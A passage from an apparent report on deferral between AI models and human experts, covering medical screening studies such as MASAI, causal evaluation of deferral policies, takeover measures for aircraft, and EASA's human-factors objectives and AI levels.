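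Comparing the team with the better of the human and the AI is also slightly unfair to the team. When the two are about equally good, the one with the higher measured score tends to be the one that was luckier, so the team has to beat an inflated score.

### Medical tests with and without a human reader

*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) studied software that sorts images of cervical cells into normal and abnormal and refers uncertain ones to a specialist. It compared a single network with the average of two networks on 917 images. The averaged version had about half the area under the risk–coverage curve, 0.0022 against 0.0045. The averaged version made no errors on the 72.8% of images where it was most confident, while the single network made its first error at 18.3% coverage.

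No specialist read the referred images, so the study measured only the model's share of the work. But we can estimate from its figures how accurate a specialist would have to be for referral to help. At 72.8% coverage, the system refers about 249 images, including all 25 that the model gets wrong, so the model alone is right on about 90% of the referred images. A specialist with the same accuracy would also make about 25 errors, and referral would not reduce the number of errors. A specialist with 97% accuracy would make about seven.

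The area under the curve also treats all errors alike. With no referrals, the averaged version made fewer errors in total than the single network but missed more abnormal images (14 compared with 10). A missed abnormality is usually worse than a false alarm, since the patient may leave the screening programme without treatment. Albzour and Lam acknowledge this, and warn that 72.8% is not a clinically validated operating point.

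MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, provides much stronger evidence, because radiologists read the images and researchers followed the patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the analysis covered 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group.

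In the AI group, software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. These include cancers that the software and radiologists together missed, whether one or two radiologists read the images.

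| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which also reports that the software cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The other rows come from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists, but doesn't establish that AI-supported reading is better.

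Most of the rise in sensitivity, the share of all cancers (including interval cancers) that screening found, comes from the extra cancers found in the AI group. Per 1,000 women, that group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but the expert panel considers a real benefit more likely because most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

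In MASAI, a radiologist read every examination and the software decided only whether a second radiologist would read it too, so the trial did not test deferral in the strict sense. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes, so the trial can't separate the effect of this advice from the effect of allocating the readings.

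The trial still measured how radiologists perform under the deferral rule, which old records can't show. In a retrospective study of Norwegian screening data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10. MASAI's rule would have sent the other 12.9% to a single radiologist. The records don't show whether that radiologist, after seeing a low score, would have found the cancer. In MASAI, radiologists worked under the rule, and the interval cancers reflect how they did.

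### Why logs can't show the effect of deferring

An organisation that already uses policy A from the first example has logs in which the model was right on 98% of its cases and the human on 90% of theirs. The human received the harder cases, on which the model would have been right only 70% of the time, so deferring those cases raised accuracy on them by 20 percentage points. The logs don't include the 70% figure, so they make the human look like the weaker of the two.

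Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat this as a problem of cause and effect. Each case has two potential outcomes. T(1) is 1 if the human would decide it correctly and 0 if not, and T(0) is the same for the model. The effect of deferring the case is T(1) − T(0), but only one of the two ever happens. The average effect on the deferred cases is

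τ = E[T(1) − T(0) | deferred].

The easiest remedy is to run the model on the deferred cases too, without using its answers. This gives T(0) for every deferred case, so τ is a simple difference in accuracy. The system's overall gain is τ multiplied by the share of cases deferred. Under policy A, this is 10% of 20 points, or 2 points, which is the difference between the model's 4.8% error rate and the team's 2.8%. Under policy B, τ is −10 points and the system loses 1 point.

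Palomba and colleagues applied this to seven deferral methods, using recorded human answers. On chest X-rays, when the model handled 80% of cases, deferring to the human raised accuracy on the deferred cases by about 26 points for male patients. For female patients, the effect was smaller and not statistically different from zero. A single accuracy figure for the whole team would not have shown this difference.

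Sometimes the missing answers can't be recovered. A hospital that hands some diagnoses to a model has no doctor's answer for them, and asking doctors to read them all again would defeat the purpose. Palomba and colleagues then use the deferral threshold itself, in a method that economists call regression discontinuity:

1. Sort the cases by the rejector's score.
2. Estimate the human's accuracy on cases just above the threshold, which the system deferred.
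3. Estimate the model's accuracy on cases just below it, which the system kept.
4. Take the difference as the effect of deferring at the threshold.

If the human is right on 82% of cases just above the threshold and the model on 76% just below, deferring raises accuracy by 6 percentage points there. The method works because cases on either side are almost alike. It assumes that nothing else would make either party's accuracy jump at the threshold. Data can provide evidence against this assumption but can never prove it. For example, if the hospital also ordered an extra scan for every case above the threshold, the 6 points would include the scan's effect.

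The result also applies only near the threshold, where the choice between human and model matters least under a good policy. It doesn't cover the hardest cases. The method needs many cases close to the threshold. Most of Palomba and colleagues' estimates on real datasets were not statistically significant.

Random assignment avoids the assumption about the threshold. A hospital could let the model, instead of a human, decide a random tenth of the cases marked for deferral, and compare the results across the whole range of difficulty. The drawback is that the hospital would knowingly give some patients the decision-maker that the policy rates as worse.

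Randomising single cases isn't enough if one deferral affects the next. Palomba and colleagues assume that the result of each case doesn't depend on who decided the others, but fatigue, queues and fading skills break this assumption. A better design randomly assigns whole shifts or clinics to a policy and compares the policies' total errors. If cases were independent, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between policy A's 2.8% error rate and policy B's 5.8% would require about 700 cases under each policy. Assigning whole shifts would require more, because cases within a shift resemble each other.

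In continuous control, evaluating a deferral policy requires simulator replays, as training does, to find out what would have happened without a takeover. Running the model in the background isn't enough, because after a takeover the aircraft is no longer where the autopilot's commands would have taken it.

### Measures for continuous control

A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, but a pilot can take over in time and still fly badly for the next half-minute. The following measures would cover the period from the takeover request to the landing. The limits in the second column are illustrative. A dash means that no test of a learned policy discussed so far used the measure with people taking over.

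| Measure | How to record it on an approach | Use with a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stable control | seconds from the request until speed and descent path stay within set limits for 10 seconds | – |
| Errors after handover | unsafe descents, wrong decisions to continue and failed landings after the request | accuracy on deferred photographs (Bondi and colleagues); robot tasks completed (ThriftyDAgger) |
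| Missed handovers | approaches where the autopilot kept control and failed, but the pilot would have succeeded | – |
| Needless handovers | handovers on approaches that the autopilot would have completed safely | – |
| Workload | performance on a second task, or the pilot's own rating | card pairs found (ThriftyDAgger) |

Time to stable control includes the period after the human's first input, when takeover time has already ended. The crew of Air France 447 responded almost at once but never achieved stable control.

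Whether a handover was missed or needless depends on what would have happened if the policy had made the opposite choice, so counting handovers is not enough to measure either. Both also have to be reported together, because a policy can avoid every missed handover by always handing over, or every needless one by never doing so.

The ThriftyDAgger study comes closest to covering this list, since it measured both what the robots achieved and how much the interventions disturbed their supervisors' card game. But the robots could wait for help, so the study offers little guidance on how quickly a person must stabilise something that keeps moving. Most other work measures only accuracy. Palomba and colleagues observe that researchers judge new deferral methods by the final accuracy of the human and the model together. They also cite a 2023 user study by Hemmer and colleagues that examined how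 deferral affects people's performance, but its task was again image classification.

For an aircraft, failed landings are the most important outcome and the hardest to measure. Distinguishing a policy with one failed landing in 1,000 approaches from one with two would take about 23,500 approaches under each. A simulator study with a few dozen pilots can't run that many, so it would have to measure time to stable control and smaller errors instead. Researchers would first need to establish that these measures predict failed landings, because a policy could improve both without reducing failed landings.

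## What does EASA ask of machine learning that shares authority with a human?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks designers to monitor a model's confidence, warn the pilot in good time, and decide how to divide tasks between the pilot and the model. Its human-factors guidance sets no minimum time budget for a handover and doesn't require a test of whether pilots are ready to take over.

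The main text is Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), which lists numbered objectives for applicants, the companies that want approval for a system. Most of the human-factors objectives come with "anticipated means of compliance", which are suggestions for how to meet them. Much of what EASA writes about startle, workload and timing appears only in these suggestions. The paper also covers air traffic control, maintenance and other parts of aviation, so it uses the term "end user", which in a cockpit means the pilot.

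### Who has authority at each level

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. EASA classifies systems into levels by what the AI does and how much authority the end user keeps. The last column of this table applies the levels to the light aircraft from the first section.

| Level | What the AI does | End user's authority | In the landing example |
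|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | supports gathering and analysing information | full | shows the runway's position on a display |
| 1B, assistance | supports a decision | full | suggests landing or breaking off |
| 2A, cooperation | acts automatically, with the user able to check every decision | full | flies the approach while the pilot checks it |
| 2B, collaboration | makes some decisions and acts on them, under supervision | partial | divides the flying with the pilot and changes the division on the way down |
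| 3A, safeguarded automation | decides and acts by itself | limited, after an alert | lands by itself unless someone responds to an alert and overrides it |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | decides and acts by itself | none | lands with nobody able to override it |

*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, also lists a Level 0 for AI that processes information without direct contact with a user or any link to decisions.

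Levels 2A and 2B differ mainly in how the pilot and the system divide the work. In EASA's terms, the allocation scheme is the set of tasks that either of them could do, and the allocation pattern is how those tasks are divided at a given moment. In one of EASA's examples, the system manages speed during a descent while the pilot manages attitude and trim. The scheme is fixed at both levels. At 2A, the designer also fixes the pattern in advance, although it can differ between phases of flight. At 2B, the pilot and the system can change the pattern in real time, which requires them to communicate and share an understanding of the situation. EASA's example of 2B is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew.

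A deferral rule could fall under either Level 2A or Level 2B. A designer could argue that a confidence threshold is 2A, because the rule for passing control to the pilot was written in advance. A rejector that accounts for the pilot's workload and moves tasks back and forth looks more like 2B. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. The level matters because EASA applies its objectives for human–AI teaming to Level 2B.

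Both Level 2 categories also assume that the pilot is watching. EASA describes the user at these levels as able to monitor the system actively and intervene in every action. It doesn't drop permanent oversight and rely on alerts until 3A. In the invented example from the first section, the pilot was not following the approach on 40% of occasions. On those occasions, an aircraft approved at 2A would in practice operate much like one at 3A, with a person who acts only after an alert. The level doesn't change when this happens, because EASA treats it as a fixed label for the most a system can do.

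EASA also writes that the end user "consistently remains accountable" at Level 2, and considers this accountability unchanged from current practice. A pilot who receives control at 200 feet, with 16 seconds to act, is therefore as accountable as one who has flown the whole approach by hand.

### Monitoring confidence and warning the pilot

Four objectives cover the confidence thresholds and out-of-distribution scores described in earlier sections. Under EXP-04, the system should indicate the level of confidence in its output. Under EXP-05, it should check that its inputs are within the limits in which the designer guarantees its performance. EASA specifies that these limits cover both the range and the distribution of the inputs, so checking that each measurement is between a minimum and a maximum isn't enough. An image's brightness and contrast could each be acceptable, but in a combination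 that never occurred in training. Under EXP-06, the system should check its outputs against performance limits, and under EXP-07, against a required level of confidence.

These objectives don't limit false alarms. A monitor that flagged a familiar image almost every second would still have the ability that EXP-05 describes. The designer would have to deal with the false alarms elsewhere, for example in the safety assessment.

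Two further objectives cover the pilot's response to the monitors. Under EXP-18, the pilot's training and instructions should include procedures for handling whatever the monitors report. Under EXP-19, the pilot should receive information about unsafe operating conditions so they can take "appropriate corrective action in a timely manner". This is the nearest EASA comes to requiring a time budget for a handover, since an alert that leaves no time to act would clearly fail it. But EASA doesn't say how an applicant should show that an alert is timely. An alert at 200 feet might pass if the applicant measured the time to the pilot's first input, but fail if they measured until the aircraft was stable.

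Under EXP-15, the applicant should define when an explanation will be available, considering how urgent the situation is, what the user needs, and the effect on the operation. EASA mentions startle only in the means of compliance, where it recommends informing the user before an action so that they aren't startled and have time to react. In its example, a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew beforehand, because the aircraft will fly differently afterwards. Disconnecting an autopilot affects the pilot much more, so the same reasoning supports a warning well before the disconnection.

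The advice is less helpful when there is little time left. EASA suggests under EXP-13 that explanations should be concise in urgent situations, and under EXP-15 it gives a time-critical situation as a case where a real-time explanation has no benefit. It makes sense to leave out how the network reached its result, but a pilot taking over at 200 feet still has to know what has failed and what is still working. Air France 447 shows the danger of leaving pilots to work this out from separate warnings. EASA doesn't distinguish between explaining the model and describing the state of the aircraft, so a designer could take its advice as a reason to leave out both.

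Some of the explaining can happen before the flight. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn in training about how a system works and can later use to interpret its behaviour. A pilot who already knows that haze makes the camera unreliable needs only a brief explanation in haze.

### What the system should know about the pilot

The teaming objectives, HF-01 to HF-09, go further than any deferral policy described so far. Under HF-01, the system should build its own picture of the situation. EASA calls this picture "situation representation" to avoid attributing awareness to a machine, and defines it to include the state of the environment, the system and the end user. On a plain reading, the end user's state includes readiness.

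The means of compliance don't fully address this, because they include no measurement of the pilot. EASA lists access to the relevant system parameters, enough past data to form an accurate picture, and enough computing capacity to process it. An applicant could follow these suggestions closely and still produce a system with detailed data on the aircraft but none on whether the pilot is looking at the runway.

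Under HF-02, the system should strengthen the pilot's own awareness by presenting information that suits the phase of flight and the pilot's current task. Under HF-03, it should support an awareness that both share. EASA adds that this shared awareness should reflect the pilot's, and that the system should change its interpretation of the situation when the pilot asks. This gives the pilot the final say, which helps when the camera is wrong and the pilot can see the runway. It works badly when the pilot has misunderstood the situation, as the crew of Air France 447 had.

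Several objectives concern decisions:

- **HF-04:** when procedures require a second check of the system's decision, the system should ask the user for it. EASA compares this with the rule in current operations that a second person checks certain actions. The check also keeps that person aware of what is happening.
- **HF-05:** in complex but normal situations, the system should notice when the user's plan is poor and argue for a better one. People under stress can fix on one solution and stop considering others. The user may reject the proposal, and the system must be able to accept this.
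- **HF-07:** when time is short, the system should detect poor decisions by the user, alert them and help. Suggested clues include the phase of flight, how quickly the user is interacting with the system, and stress in the voice.
- **HF-08:** the system should be able to propose alternatives and give reasons for them.

For HF-07, EASA also suggests that the system leave enough time for the user to carry out the right action. As with EXP-19, EASA doesn't give a figure or a method for finding one. Voice stress is a doubtful sign of poor decisions, because a pilot who is alone and concentrating may say nothing.

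HF-09 is the most relevant to deferral because it concerns changes to the division of tasks during a flight. The system should be able to make such changes and accept them from the user. EASA gives two examples. A pilot could tell the system to handle communication for the rest of the flight, or ask it to carry out a check while the pilot is busy on the radio. Both move work from the pilot to the system at the pilot's request. EASA gives no example of a handover, which moves work from the system to the pilot, usually at a moment the pilot didn't choose.

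The means of compliance for HF-09 do include one useful idea, that both parties will need to know each other's level of situation awareness. In a takeover, the system would have to estimate whether the pilot is following the approach before asking them to fly it. But this is a suggestion, not an objective, and EASA doesn't describe how to make the estimate or what level of awareness would be enough.

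Under HF-25, EASA expects a system to adjust how it communicates according to the user's state, including workload, fatigue and stress. While the pilot is talking to a controller, for example, it might show a message on a display instead of speaking. A system that met this objective would already have an estimate of the pilot's workload. EASA's guidance describes using that estimate to choose between speech and a display, but not to decide whether or when to hand over control.

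### When the system fails

HF-06 covers complex situations in which something has gone wrong. The system should identify the problem, explain its cause, propose what to do, and describe the consequences. EASA wants the system to distinguish between three conditions: it has stopped working, it is working but its output is wrong, or it could work but its input information is unreliable. In the landing example, these might be a failed processor, a network that mistakes a taxiway for the runway, and a camera covered in ice.

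The distinction is useful to a pilot because each of the three faults calls for a different response. It is also hard to make, since a low confidence score doesn't show which fault has occurred, and a network that misidentifies a taxiway as the runway with high confidence may produce no alarm.

HF-31 to HF-34 deal with failures more generally. The system should diagnose the failure, propose a solution, help the user carry it out, and tell the user that it keeps a log for later analysis. EASA suggests telling users what went wrong, why, how it affects the output, what backups exist, and how long the repair should take, and giving them a way to seek help. The repair time and help channel suit a maintenance office better than a cockpit on approach, which shows how hard it is to write one set of objectives for every part of aviation.

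Under HF-33, EASA suggests that the system propose a solution and act once the user confirms it. This prevents the software from surprising the pilot, but a pilot who doesn't respond can block the solution.

Elsewhere in the paper, under safety risk mitigation, EASA describes a fallback that need not rely on the human. A monitor checks the AI's output and, if necessary, shuts the AI out and lets a conventional backup system take over. In the landing example, a safe automatic climb made a late response by the pilot much less dangerous. But EASA recommends this kind of mitigation for the risk that remains when a designer cannot fully explain the model or assure its training. It doesn't mention a person's failure to respond as a reason for a fallback.

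### Skills and reliance

Three objectives in other parts of the paper concern how automation affects people over months or years. Under ET-07, the applicant should identify new skills that users will need. Under ET-08, the applicant should assess the risk that users lose skills, then reduce it by analyzing their training needs and training them accordingly.

Under ET-02, the applicant should ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating over-reliance". No designer could promise this. EASA expects users to rely on AI systems more as the systems become more reliable, without fully understanding their limitations, and lists this among the likely causes of new errors. An objective to measure reliance and keep it within set bounds would be easier to meet honestly.

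Existing aviation rules also don't cover a pilot who takes over and understands the situation but flies badly after months of relying on the autopilot. For large aeroplanes, EASA's certification specification CS 25.1302, which Issue 02 builds on, requires equipment that lets crews manage their errors. That requirement excludes errors of skill in manual flying and assumes that a qualified pilot can fly the aircraft.

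### Should there be a number?

The human-factors chapter has 34 HF objectives and ten objectives on explaining the system to its users. None sets a minimum time budget, defines readiness, or requires the applicant to measure takeover time. The closest passages call for "timely" action, "timely" intervention and "sufficient" time.

There are good reasons not to set a fixed minimum time in general guidance. The time people need depends on what they were doing, what has gone wrong, and how long they have to respond. Seven seconds, a figure from earlier reviews of driving studies, might be ample for pressing a button but far too short for diagnosing a failure like that of Air France 447. A designer who met a fixed minimum might also stop asking whether it was enough. EASA lets the applicant choose a time budget that suits the aircraft.

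These reasons don't apply to a requirement to measure. Without setting the number, EASA could ask applicants to show what share of pilots reach stable control within the shortest time budget the design allows. The tests would need pilots who aren't expecting a handover and have been flying with the automation long enough for their attention to drift.

EASA already suggests tests that could supply most of the missing evidence if they also recorded what happens after a handover. It suggests rigorous testing with as wide a range of users as possible (HF-26), and user trials to show that the system's picture of the situation matches the user's, at both 2A and 2B (HF-27). The data that EASA requires to be recorded in service could add more evidence. Under EXP-09, these records should make it possible to reconstruct how the system and the user interacted before an accident, and to follow trends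 in unexpected behaviour over time.

EASA recognises the problem in the conference paper of September 2026, where it writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. This is the right question to ask about a pilot who gets a takeover request at 200 feet, but the paper gives no criterion for a satisfactory answer.

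### A confidence threshold on approach

Suppose the designer of the landing system adds a single confidence threshold. When the network's confidence falls below it, the system sounds an alert for the pilot to take over. This table compares the design with the objectives.

| Objective | Does the threshold meet it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04, indicate confidence | yes, if the score is a sound measure of uncertainty | – |
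| EXP-05, check the inputs | no | a check on the aircraft's position and on how familiar the image is |
| EXP-06, check the outputs | no | a test of the computed position, such as projecting the runway back into the image |
| EXP-07, check confidence against a required level | yes | – |
| EXP-15, define the timing of explanations | no | a decision on when to tell the pilot, and how much |
| EXP-18, procedures for the monitors' results | no | a trained response to the alert |
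| EXP-19, timely information | only if confidence falls early enough | a forecast of conditions further down the approach |
| HF-01, picture of the situation | no | data on the pilot as well as the aircraft |
| HF-06 and HF-31, diagnosis | no | the reason for the low confidence |
| HF-09, change the division of tasks | in part | a way for the pilot to refuse or to offer control back |

The threshold meets the objectives about the model's own confidence but few others. Most of the gaps have known remedies. The designer could add an out-of-distribution score, a consistency check, a short message about what has failed, and a procedure for the pilot to practise.

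A design with all these additions could still hand over too late. In the earlier calculation, a handover at 200 feet gave a 21% chance of a failed landing, compared with 10% if the autopilot kept control. An applicant who classed the system as 2A could leave out HF-01 and HF-09, and without them would have no reason to find out about the pilot's state. Whether anyone noticed that the handover came too late would then depend on how EASA's staff interpreted "timely" in EXP-19.

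### Systems that Issue 02 leaves out

A landing system might not qualify for approval. Aviation engineers give each part of a system a development assurance level, from A for the most critical functions downwards, which determines how rigorously they must develop it. EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in parts below level B. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only at level D. Paul and colleagues analysed a hypothetical runway alignment system at level A, which would therefore be too critical. An autopilot that relied on a network for its final descent would probably be too critical as well, unless other equipment could catch the network's errors.

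Issue 02 also covers only models that stay frozen after approval. This excludes several of the deferral methods that take most account of the person. The systems of Wu et al., Dang et al. and Saketos et al. all learn during use how accurate the humans or the model are. Issue 02 doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, which excludes fatigue-aware deferral in the style of FALCON, because it trains a policy through rewards. Standard learning to defer fits the scope best, since it uses labelled examples and its rejector can stay frozen, but it assumes that the human's accuracy never changes.

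The restriction is reasonable for safety. A rejector that changed its rules in service could behave differently from the one EASA approved, and some of these methods learn by trying handovers at random. But a frozen rejector must get its information about the pilot from inputs that vary during the flight, such as gaze or recent actions. This is possible in principle, since the rejector of Mou and colleagues can carry forward a summary of a person's recent results without retraining.

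### Guidance, proposals and binding rules

EASA published Issue 02 as guidance in March 2024 and describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. It can still affect an applicant, because EASA may refer to it in the documents for a certification project.

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the terms of reference for a rulemaking task, the step towards regulation. EASA plans to write a general framework and supporting material first, then adapt the rules for each domain. The regulations to be amended include those on airworthiness, air operations, aircrew and the licensing of air traffic controllers. The aircrew and operations rules seem the natural place for requirements on training and practice, which a design standard can't enforce. Because EASA bases the work on Issue 02, the new rules could also lack a measure of readiness unless somebody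 adds one.

EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA's page for the notice describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the notice covers Levels 1 and 2, including human factors, and a second notice, due in 2026, would apply the framework to individual domains. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA was moving towards domain-specific requirements.

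EASA is also extending the guidance. On 3 June 2026 it published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) says the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. The guidance would then cover reward-trained deferral policies. It would also cover Level 3A, where a measure of readiness is most needed because a person who hasn't been watching must respond to an alert.

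The AI Act itself is binding law and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Article 14 requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 14 contains no time budget either. It mainly covers a person's power to intervene, whereas a handover also requires the person to fly the aircraft after the system stops.

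Article 14 of the EU AI Act affects aviation mostly through EASA's own rules. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that new aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA's rules for individual domains are therefore the place to set how much time and preparation a pilot should have.
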